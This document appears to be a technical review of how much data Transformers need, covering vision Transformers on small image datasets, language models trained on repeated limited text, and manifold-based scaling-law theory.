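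They then replaced the extra class token with a learned weighted average of all the final tokens, and the patches with a convolutional tokenizer, which slides small overlapping filters across the picture before the first attention layer. The smallest such network, with 0.28 million parameters, reached 89.8 percent accuracy. A network with 3.8 million parameters reached 96.5 percent after 300 epochs and 98.0 percent after 5,000.

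Hassani and colleagues also added the changes one at a time, under a simpler training recipe, and found that convolution accounted for a small part of the improvement. Reducing the patches from 16 pixels to 8 raised accuracy by 11.6 points. With 4-pixel patches, the weighted average added 4.5 points, augmentation 3.7 and tuning 0.7. Replacing the patches with a two-layer convolutional tokenizer then added 1.2 points with about the same amount of computation.

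Removing the position markers lowered the accuracy of a plain small Transformer by 7.3 points, but lowered that of the versions with a convolutional tokenizer by only 0.2 to 1.7, because the convolutional filters already carry information about which parts of an image are next to each other. When Hassani and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to as few as 500 pictures per class, the convolutional version also had its clearest lead over the plain one on the smallest subsets. Building locality into the model seems to reduce the amount of training data it needs.

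*Efficient Training of Visual Transformers with Small Datasets* (Liu, Sangineto and colleagues, 2021) compared three Transformers with some built-in locality. CvT uses convolutions inside its attention layers, Swin restricts attention to small windows, and T2T builds its tokens from overlapping patches. All three reach between 81 and 82 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Trained from scratch for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, CvT scored 89.0 percent, Swin 59.5 and T2T 84.2, while a ResNet of similar size scored 91.8. A plain ViT-Base, about four times as large, scored 71.7. Across ten small and medium datasets, CvT beat the ResNet on four and lost on six.

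Liu and colleagues then also trained the networks to predict how far apart two patches were in the image. This teaches spatial relations through the training objective, without changing the architecture. It raised Swin's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.5 to 83.9 percent, while the plain ViT-Base gained 2.2 points and the ResNet almost nothing.

Swin's failures are more likely due to training that went badly under settings chosen for ImageNet than to too little data. Two of the datasets had about 121,000 training pictures each, one of photographs and realistic images and the other of quick line drawings. Swin scored 73 percent on the first and 24 percent on the second, while the ResNet scored 75 and 71 percent. The additional task raised Swin's score on the drawings to 69 percent without new pictures.

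| Network, trained from scratch | Training pictures | Source of added locality | Accuracy | Convolutional network in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, Touvron and colleagues | ImageNet | none | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| DeiT with a convolutional teacher | ImageNet | the teacher's answers | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| DeiT | CIFAR-10 | none | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Small plain Transformer, Hassani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | none | 93.6% | 95.1% |
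| Convolutional tokenizer, similar compute | CIFAR-10 | filters before attention | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| CvT, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | convolutions in the attention layers | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Swin | CIFAR-10 | attention within windows | 59.5% | 91.8% |

### What equal data leaves unequal

When two networks are trained on the same images, better data can't explain why one outperforms the other. The cause may instead be a training recipe that suits one of them, extra parameters or computation, or the number of tokens. In Hassani and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer that scored 96.5 percent used more than four times as much computation per image as the ResNet that scored 95.1 percent. Transformers and ResNets that used similar amounts of computation scored about the same.

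Comparing a Transformer with a convolutional network's original score can be misleading, because training methods have since improved. On the same ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 scored 77.2 percent in its original form and 79.8 percent with the training methods of 2021. Hassani and colleagues list a Vision Transformer of similar size at 79.9 percent, so nearly all of its apparent lead of almost three points over the original ResNet-50 comes from training. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) also treats the training procedure as a difference to control for, and reports that a modernised network made entirely of standard convolutional parts competes well with Transformers. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a retrospective thesis, notes that modern training also brings ResNets close to the original Vision Transformer's accuracy.

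Training both networks with identical settings can make the comparison unfair, because settings that work well for one may work badly for the other. Tuning each separately is fairer, but the result then depends on how much effort went into the tuning. Results on a set of 2,040 flower photographs show how large the effect can be. Liu and colleagues trained CvT on it from scratch and got 54 percent accuracy. Hassani and colleagues report 97 percent without pretraining for a network of about the same size that also combines convolution with attention. Architecture is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap. Hassani and colleagues tuned their settings more and normally trained for 300 epochs, compared with 100 for Liu and colleagues.

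Data augmentation also complicates the comparison. Training on randomly shifted copies of a picture teaches a network that a cat is still a cat when it appears elsewhere in the frame. Much of this is already built into the design of a convolutional network. A Transformer that learns from 50,000 pictures with augmentation has used little unique data, but people used the copies to supply some of the assumptions its design lacks.

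### Transformers trained on a chick's view

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) uses newborn chicks as the baseline instead. The behavioural data came from an earlier experiment with 35 chicks, and *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* uses the same data. Each chick hatched in darkness and spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed this object from new angles and another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object.

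Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and moved a simulated chick around in them, recording 80,000 small images for each of the four rearing conditions. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of experience. They trained Vision Transformers on these images without labels, adjusting the networks to produce similar outputs for views less than a third of a second apart. They then froze each network, trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart, and tested the classifier on a viewing angle left out of its training. The smallest Transformer did about as well as the chicks, and the others matched or clearly beat them. Performance improved steadily as the number of training images rose from zero to 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000, and larger networks needed no more images than smaller ones.

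As a test of how much data a Transformer needs, the study has several gaps:

- The classifier learned from 11,000 labelled images that showed both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks had no labels and met the second object only in the test. A version without labels scored above chance.
- The number of images was not matched. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's brain may process 430,000 images on its first day, so the animal is not clearly a learner from little data.
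- The task was to separate two objects in an otherwise empty chamber. The simulated chick's position, the direction of its body and head, and the angle of the object determine each view, which comes to about seven numbers. Success here says little about photographs of a thousand kinds of thing.

Convolutional networks trained on the same simulated images did better still, beating the main Transformer by 7.3 percent and a second type of Transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of video, by 19.6 percent. Pandey and colleagues suggest that built-in locality may be the reason but did not test this. Their results agree with the other evidence on how Transformers compare with convolutional networks.

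### Small datasets in 2025 and 2026

The belief that Transformers need unusually large datasets persists, although much of its support is gone. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) cites Dosovitskiy and colleagues for the expectation that a Transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR will perform worse than a ResNet of similar size. *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026) calls Vision Transformers "ill-suited for small-scale datasets like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100", although its own experiments train them on both datasets.

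Vision Transformers can now get respectable results on small datasets with ordinary training. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), a Vision Transformer with standard initialization, trained for 300 epochs, reached 91.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 68.5 percent on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures spread over 100 classes. Hassani and colleagues got similar scores of 91.6 and 68.3 percent from a ResNet-50, though the training methods differ and specialised convolutional networks score higher.

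The same work then warmed up the Transformer on program-generated data that contained no images. Accuracy rose to 92.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 72.0 percent on CIFAR-100. Warming up on computer-generated pictures of fractals lowered both scores. The improvement cannot come from knowledge of what pictures look like, so an untrained Transformer probably lacks more than locality. It may need some of its training data to get its attention layers into a usable state.

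Better initialization can also make up for having fewer pretraining images. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) pretrained Vision Transformers on ImageNet and used part of their weights to initialize a smaller network, which was then trained on CIFAR-100. The smaller network reached 81.0 percent accuracy when the larger models were pretrained with the new initialization, and 79.7 percent when they were pretrained with the usual one. Pretraining with the usual initialization on ImageNet-21k, which has about 11 times as many images, gave 81.1 percent. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of food photographs.

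Designers still build locality into Transformers for medical images. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) describes Vision Transformers as data-hungry and compares a new small-data design with CvT, the compact convolutional Transformer of 2021 and one other model. The new design had the highest accuracy on three of seven image collections and tied for the highest on a fourth. The compact convolutional Transformer was still the most accurate on two, which contained breast and retina images.

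Even the plain Vision Transformer assumes some locality, since it treats each patch of neighbouring pixels as a unit. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) removed this assumption by making every pixel of a CIFAR-100 picture its own token. It then added locality in another form, derived from paths that wind through the whole picture while staying mostly among neighbouring pixels, and this addition raised accuracy by more than 7 percent. Adding the same kind of locality with ordinary patches and the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet brought only small gains, 0.6 points in one test. The patches, the extra pictures, or both could explain the difference, because both changed between the two experiments.

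## Language models trained on a fixed, small text

The Chinchilla runs never repeated their text, so separating the benefit of new text from the benefit of more training requires experiments that hold the text fixed and increase the compute. Such experiments also matter in practice because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. At those rates, the text would grow by 16 percent over five years and the compute would grow about 1,000-fold.

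### How often a text can be repeated

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text, and that further epochs soon add little. Their formula has the same form as the Chinchilla scaling law but replaces the number of tokens with an effective number, which grows more slowly with each epoch and eventually levels off.

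Kim and colleagues trained a Transformer with 300 million parameters repeatedly on 200 million tokens, and its loss on fresh text fell at first and then rose. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues cannot reproduce that rise, because under it an extra epoch never increases the loss. They had acknowledged this problem and had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting the formula.

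Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. With n unique tokens, N parameters and R epochs, their formula is

L = E + A/N^α_N + B/(nR)^α + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/n^γ)^κ

where P, δ, γ and κ are further constants from the fit. The third term treats a repeated token as if it were new, and the last term charges for the repetition. The charge is zero for a single epoch. It grows with the number of epochs and with the size of the model relative to the text, because a larger network can memorise more of what it rereads. At some point another epoch costs more than it brings.

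The size of the penalty depends on how the network is trained. Weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting, shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent.

### Weight decay, larger models and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They first trained baseline models with the usual weight decay of 0.1, tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each model size. Increasing the model size soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

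They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best value rose with model size, reaching 3.2 for the two largest models, more than 30 times the usual setting. With this change the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and they fitted

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The constant 3.43 is an asymptote, the loss that an infinitely large model would approach on this text with this recipe. It is far above the irreducible loss, because 200 million tokens do not contain everything that is predictable about English.

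Kim and colleagues then tried ensembling, training several networks of 300 million parameters on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaging their outputs. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43. With an unlimited number of networks, the fitted loss is 3.34, or 3.27 if each network trains for more epochs with less weight decay. If both the number of networks and their size grow without limit, the fitted loss is 3.17.

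They calculated how much unique text the baseline recipe would need to reach each of these losses. It would need 2.29 times as much text to match strong weight decay with unlimited model size, and 5.17 times as much to match the combination with ensembles. The second figure depends on two successive extrapolations, the first from at most five networks to infinitely many and the second from four model sizes to infinite size. To match the best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, the baseline would need 3.75 times as much text.

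#### Why these changes reduce overfitting

Under weight decay, a parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. A pattern that occurs in thousands of passages, such as a plural noun taking a plural verb, often reinforces the same parameters. The exact wording of one passage is reinforced only when the model trains on that passage, so decay tends to erase it first. Each extra epoch reinforces that wording again, which is one reason heavy repetition needs stronger decay.

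Averaging reduces a different part of the error. If each network's prediction contains a random error with variance v, and the errors of different networks are unrelated, the average of K predictions has an error variance of v/K. Kim and colleagues found that the part of the loss that ensembling could remove fell roughly as 1/K. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the networks share, so the loss levels off above the irreducible loss. This also helps explain why networks in a large ensemble should fit their text more closely than a network used alone. The closer fit adds random error, but averaging cancels much of it and keeps what each network gained from the additional training.

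#### A shifted curve with the same slope

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a data scaling law to each recipe. All three laws had exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and irreducible losses between 1.89 and 1.96. Strong weight decay and ensembling therefore seem to divide the amount of text needed by a roughly constant factor without making the curve steeper. Each law has three constants fitted to four points, so a modest change in slope could have gone unnoticed.

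The shallow slope also makes the data savings look large. If the irreducible loss is about 1.9, the best recipe cuts the excess loss at 200 million tokens from 1.85 to 1.27, or by a little under a third. With an exponent near 0.235, that cut matches the effect of about five times as much text, and halving the excess loss would take about 19 times as much unique text, even with unlimited compute. With the exponent of 0.37 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, the same cut would match the effect of less than three times as much text.

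#### Smaller models and mathematics text

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every network in it must process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks to generate text, then trained a single new network of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new network's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single network trained the ordinary way with strong weight decay. The new network was one-eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83 percent of its improvement over that single network. When one network generated the text for another of the same size, the second network's loss matched the 3.43 asymptote.

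Their largest figure, a 17.5-fold saving in data, comes from further training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished language model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematics text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. One model trained repeatedly on the 4 billion tokens scored 35.8 percent. Stronger weight decay did not help here. All the models had already learned English and some mathematics from Llama's pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about Transformers trained from scratch.

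### Batch size and the arrangement of the text

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied the batch size, which Kim and colleagues had fixed. The batch size is the number of passages over which training averages before each change to the parameters. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs. The main experiments trained Transformers with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, and further runs used 0.333 billion and 3 billion tokens.

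The best batch size was 64 passages, far below the 512 to 2,048 common in published recipes for models of similar size. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised its best number of epochs from 8 to 20. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which way to move the parameters, and Min suggests that this noise helps prevent memorising. Below 64, the losses rose again because the additional steps mostly improved the fit to the training text.

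How the text is divided into passages matters too. Training programs usually join documents end to end and cut the result into passages of equal length. If they do this only once, the network trains on identical passages in every epoch. Min rejoined and recut the documents for each epoch, so the passages combined the same text in new ways. With this change and stronger control of the word vectors, the largest model's loss fell to 2.946 after 32 epochs. The smallest model kept improving for 240 epochs.

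Those 240 epochs are consistent with the earlier figure of four. Muennighoff and colleagues describe how long a repeated token stays nearly as useful as a new one, whereas Min counts epochs until the loss stops falling, however small the gains have become. But the point at which repetition starts to do harm depends on the training recipe, so it cannot be a fixed property of Transformers or of text.

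Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, turned the tuning into a formula. In 110 combinations of text size, model size and epochs, the best weight decay grew as

n^(−0.87) · N^0.40 · R^0.66

so doubling the epochs raises it by 58 percent and doubling the text lowers it by 45 percent. Earlier recipes kept weight decay constant at all scales. On 100 million tokens, such a recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations, and then got worse with more compute. With adjusted weight decay and ensembles, Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 at the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. Min, by contrast, found that with batches of 64 the best weight decay was the same after one epoch as after twenty. Baron and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so strong weight decay may partly make up for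 batches that are too large.

Even with unlimited money for compute, training time would be hard to reduce, because small batches mean more training steps and each step has to wait for the previous one. By Min's extrapolation, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens could need over 20 years to get close to its best loss.

### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model usually has the same Transformer architecture but is trained on a different task. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the task is slightly different each time a passage is repeated.

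*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that autoregressive models do better at the compute-optimal amount of training, but that diffusion models overtake them when both keep training on repeated text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues found the same crossover on a larger scale. Their diffusion model of 1.7 billion parameters overtook its autoregressive counterpart on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 epochs. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters, was trained on 1 billion unique tokens and scored above 33 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Ni and colleagues argue that random noise also helps autoregressive models but cannot close the gap.

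Later experiments put most of the advantage down to weak safeguards on the autoregressive side. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do as well or better when they train with weight decay and with random parts of the network switched off. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens with two levels of weight decay:

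| Model with 257 million parameters | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's lead disappeared. The last two losses do not show which model is better, because the method for diffusion models gives only an upper limit on the loss. Xu and colleagues found comparable results at 140 and 664 million parameters. They did not test anything as large as Ni and colleagues' Python experiment, where a real difference might remain.

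Hiding tokens still has some value of its own. Xu and colleagues kept the autoregressive model and its strong weight decay, and trained it to predict the next token from partly hidden passages as well as complete ones. The loss fell at every model size, by 0.006 for the smallest and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes the same approach, altering the text randomly as in diffusion training and leaving the autoregressive model unchanged.

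Xu and colleagues also found that the penalty for having little text grows with the size of the model. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and data, so it predicts the same penalty for every model. A formula that lets size and data interact better fitted both their training runs and those of Kim and colleagues. How much text a new method saves therefore depends on the size of the model used to test it.

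### The NanoGPT Slowrun

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), run by the research company Q Labs, is a contest in which entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with as much compute as they like. The lowest loss on held-out text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble trained on those tokens matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. Each network in the ensemble had 1.8 billion parameters, for a total of 18 billion. Halfway through training, the networks began to run ten of their middle layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters.

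By June the figure had reached 12.9 times. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed to build an ensemble by taking many networks from one training run. They raised and lowered the learning rate in two-epoch cycles and saved a copy of the network after each one. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the previous one. They then used a small held-out text to decide how much weight each copy should get. Only two of the eight copies chosen this way were among the eight with the lowest individual losses, because the others corrected mistakes that the best copies shared.

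With 256 epochs in total, this method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for an ensemble of eight separately trained networks. A run of 960 epochs reached 2.987. The best version at 256 epochs used 128 copies, each of which has to process every token of an answer.

| Source | Unique tokens | Method | Worth this many times the text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | one model, strong weight decay | 2.1 | tuned repetition, usual weight decay |
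| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | ensemble of five | 3.75 | the same |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | unlimited ensemble (extrapolated) | 5.17 | the same |
| Xu and colleagues | 200 to 400 million | partly hidden passages | about 1.3 | strong weight decay |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million | ensemble, repeated layers | 10 | a standard language model |
| Mandal and colleagues, June 2026 | 100 million | saved copies from five runs | 12.9 | the Slowrun baseline |

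These multiples have different baselines, so the Slowrun's 12.9 does not mean its method is two and a half times as good as Kim and colleagues'. The contest also uses a single amount of text, so its results cannot show whether the slope has changed. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates Baron and colleagues' formula to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, where it gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule. But the formula comes from runs on at most 400 million tokens, and the proposed compute is a billion times the largest amount for which Baron and colleagues report a loss.

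The methods seem to work outside ordinary text. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied one repeated-data recipe to molecules, DNA and crystals, each written as a string of characters. It matched the usual recipes trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. Part of scientific Transformers' apparent need for data therefore comes from how people train them.

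Artificial data has been less useful than repetition. Stern and colleagues first trained Transformers on artificial data, such as long strings of correctly nested brackets, hoping to teach them about structure before they saw any English. With total compute fixed, they got a lower loss by spending all of it on repeated passes over 100 million tokens of real text. When they added the artificial stage on top of the normal training, it helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. This would be expected if the brackets supplied a mild inductive bias that enough text makes unnecessary.

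### Abilities that the loss can miss

Nearly all of these savings are measured by validation loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text. The loss averages over all tokens, and predicting most of them depends on grammar, common phrases and the topic at hand. A model can get better at predicting these tokens and still have learned few facts. Repeated training on the same 100 million tokens cannot teach it a fact that is not in them, and testing on text from a different source might also reveal weaknesses.

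There is some evidence that the gains extend beyond the loss. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by validation loss alone and only then ran three tests of simple science and everyday physical reasoning. Their best ensemble beat their best model with ordinary weight decay by 9 percent on average. On the same tests, Mandal and colleagues estimate a 16-fold saving in text, slightly more than for the loss. But small models can already do fairly well on these tests. On the hardest, a set of elementary science questions, the 960-epoch system answered 49 percent correctly.

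BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, tests a wider range of abilities. Entrants train models on either 10 million words or 100 million, which is roughly what a child might encounter while growing up. The text includes transcribed conversation and children's books. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report that the winning systems outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winner, ELC-BERT, filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and each of its layers could draw on the outputs of all earlier layers in learned proportions. Many entrants tried presenting the text in order of increasing difficulty, with little success.

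The 2024 BabyLM winner, GPT-BERT, trained one Transformer both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. A similar combination later helped Xu and colleagues. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that scores rose strongly with computation. For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten epochs, so the contest tests learning from limited exposure as well as limited text.

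BabyLM's scores depend a good deal on grammar, which is tested partly by having a model choose the correct sentence from a pair. A hundred million words contain many examples of verbs agreeing with their subjects, but few mentions of any particular fact. In 2024 the organisers added a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people. Their baseline models scored close to guessing on it, even after training on all 100 million words.

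## The mathematics of learning on a low-dimensional manifold

The claim that a smooth, low-dimensional problem needs little data is based on a short counting argument, which gives a power law whose exponent shrinks as the dimension grows.

### Cutting a cube into cells

Sharma and Kaplan start with a function f on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The function satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant H. Cutting each side of the cube into pieces of length s gives

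N = s^(−d)

small cells. The simplest approximation stores one number per cell, such as the value of f at its centre. No two points in a cell are more than s√d apart, so the stored number is wrong by at most H·s·√d. Since s = N^(−1/d),

squared error ≤ H²·d·s² = H²·d·N^(−2/d)

A linear function in each cell approximates f better than a constant. If the slope of f also changes gradually, the error within a cell is proportional to s², so the squared error falls as s⁴, or N^(−4/d). Each linear piece takes d + 1 numbers instead of one, which changes the constant factor but not the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan expect 4/d to be the relevant exponent for neural networks, because many networks compute piecewise linear functions. The same exponent applies to the excess loss of a model that predicts probabilities, because that loss grows with the square of small errors in the probabilities.

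To extend the argument from a cube to a real network, Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a trained network maps its inputs onto a d-dimensional manifold and uses extra parameters to divide this manifold more finely. The manifold depends on the task as well as the data. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can ignore the background, so its d may be smaller than the number of coordinates needed to describe the pictures.

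The conjecture would also explain why power laws hold over such long ranges. In 20 dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes about a million times as many cells, so model size grows by six orders of magnitude while resolution only doubles. The power law ends when the network starts to overfit a finite dataset or when only irreducible loss remains. Sharma and Kaplan suggest it could also end if the manifold is shaped like a pancake and only very large models can resolve its thickness.

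The exponent 4/d is a lower limit, because a function with a simple structure can be much easier to learn. Suppose f is a sum of ten functions, each with its own two variables. Dividing the full 20-dimensional space into cells gives an exponent of 4/20, or 0.2. A network that learns the ten functions separately needs only two-dimensional cells, so its exponent is 4/2, or 2. On this theory, a small exponent implies a high dimension, but the exponent can also be large when the dimension is high.

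### From parameters to examples

In the cube argument, N counts parameters and data is unlimited, so 2/d and 4/d are exponents for model size. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data using the distances between examples. If n examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold, each occupies about 1/n of it, a region roughly n^(−1/d) wide. A new input therefore typically lies about that far from the nearest training example.

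If a very large network reproduces every training answer exactly, and both the network and the true function are Lipschitz, then the two agree at the training example nearest a new input, and their difference at the new input is at most proportional to its distance from that example. The error is therefore at most proportional to n^(−1/d), and the squared error to n^(−2/d). If the network forms an accurate piecewise linear approximation, Bahri and colleagues expect the squared error to scale as n^(−4/d), again giving an exponent of 4/d. They prove only upper bounds, but argue that these are also reasonable estimates for typical functions.

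Bahri and colleagues call this case resolution-limited, because the loss depends on how finely the examples, or the parameters, resolve the manifold. The contrasting case is variance-limited. If the model's size stays fixed while the number of examples, n, grows indefinitely, the loss approaches a limit set by the model, and the difference from that limit shrinks as 1/n regardless of the manifold's dimension. This happens because an average over n examples has a variance proportional to 1/n, and this randomness slightly shifts the parameters that training finds. They measured exponents close to 1 for networks of about a thousand parameters trained on much larger datasets, with several architectures and kinds of data.

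An exponent of 1 from a tiny network with plentiful data therefore gives no information about the data manifold. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) objects to treating the two cases as separate regimes. In the linear models it analyses, the bottleneck resource has an exponent that depends on the data, while the plentiful resource has an exponent of 1. Developers of large language models keep increasing both resources, so *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the resolution-limited case more relevant to these models. It also lists the manifold argument as one of at least three explanations of that case.

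Bahri and colleagues also worked out a simplified model in which the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Such a model has a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional manifold, and is otherwise typical, the exponents for data and model size are both t/d. As in the theorem for Transformers, the rate depends on both smoothness and dimension.

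### A theorem for Transformers

None of the argument so far involves attention. Havrilla and Liao prove a version for Transformers that learn a function f on a d-dimensional manifold inside an m-dimensional space. The function satisfies the Hölder condition with smoothness β, which is at most 1. The learner receives n independently chosen inputs, each with the exact value of f. Let T be the Transformer, within a suitable class, that has the smallest average squared error on these examples. Its expected squared error on a new input from the same source satisfies

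E[(T(x) − f(x))²] ≤ C · m · d² · n^(−2β/(2β+d))

where C stands for logarithmic factors and properties of the manifold. In words, the error falls at least as fast as a power law in the number of examples.

Havrilla and Liao's proof starts by covering the manifold with balls and projecting the patch inside each ball onto a flat d-dimensional space. These patches, called charts, must be small enough to flatten, and how small depends on the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point near the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A curve that doubles back on itself has a reach of at most half the gap between its strands.

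Havrilla and Liao count cells on each chart as before. A cell of side s now gives an error of about s^β, so reaching error ε takes about ε^(−d/β) cells. They then choose attention and feed-forward parameters by hand so that the network computes an input's local coordinates and blends the values stored for nearby cells. This construction involves no training. It shows that the class contains a Transformer with error ε.

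The last step bounds the cost of picking a good network using only n examples. The covering number of a class is the number of networks needed to represent every member to within a given tolerance. A class with a larger covering number contains more networks that could fit the examples by luck. The logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to N, which adds an error of about N/n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

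squared error ≲ N^(−2β/d) + N/n

Adding parameters shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The terms balance when N is about n^(d/(2β+d)), and substituting that value gives the rate in the theorem.

For a Lipschitz function, with β = 1, the exponent is 2/(2+d). Halving the bound takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10^((2+d)/2) times as much:

| Intrinsic dimension | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the bound | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
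|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 4 | 0.33 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 16 | 0.11 | 512 times | 1 billion times |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 2 × 10^15 times | 10^51 times |

The exponent can also be written as 2/(2 + d/β), so it depends only on the ratio of dimension to smoothness. A function with β = 1/2 on an 8-dimensional manifold has the same rate as a Lipschitz function on a 16-dimensional one. The intrinsic dimension alone therefore doesn't determine how quickly the bound falls.

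### From a rate to a dataset size

These multiples compare one dataset with another, without showing how large the first must be. If the bound is K·n^(−2/(2+d)), getting it down to ε takes

n = (K/ε)^((2+d)/2)

examples. A constant K ten times larger raises this number by a factor of 100 at d = 2 and a billion at d = 16. The constant matters as much as the rate, and nobody knows it for a real dataset.

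The filmed pendulum shows how loose the bound can be. Each pair of frames contains m = 98,304 numbers, and d = 2, so m·d² is 393,216. Suppose C and β are both 1 and the quantity to predict lies between −1 and 1. Always predicting zero then gives a squared error of at most 1, while the theorem's bound falls below 1 only after 393,216² examples, or about 155 billion pairs of frames. If a Transformer learned the pendulum from a few thousand frames, that would fit the general argument, but we could not have predicted that result from this theorem.

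The constant also depends on the manifold's shape. The number of charts grows with the manifold's surface area, and halving the reach can multiply the number by 2^d, so a tightly folded manifold can need more charts than a gently curved one of equal dimension and area. A newer theorem in Shi and Liao's *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) includes a constant equal to the manifold's volume times 3^d·d^(d/2). At d = 16, this multiplies the volume by about 1.8 × 10^17. Such numbers partly reflect what was convenient to prove, and the true requirements may be far smaller. In *The Manifold-Index Model*, Wu and Maggioni (2026) warn that constants can grow exponentially with the ambient dimension even when the rate does not depend on it, and that papers often leave these constants unstated.

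Havrilla and Liao assume exact answers. If the examples are also evenly spread, a learner can copy the answer of the nearest example. For a Lipschitz function, the squared error of this method falls as n^(−2/d), which is faster than the theorem's n^(−2/(2+d)). In two dimensions, that is 1/n compared with 1/√n. The theorem thus guarantees less for a Transformer than a lookup table achieves. The slower rate is natural when the answers contain noise, because the learner must then average over several neighbours. Shi and Liao prove that rate for noisy answers, apart from a logarithmic factor.

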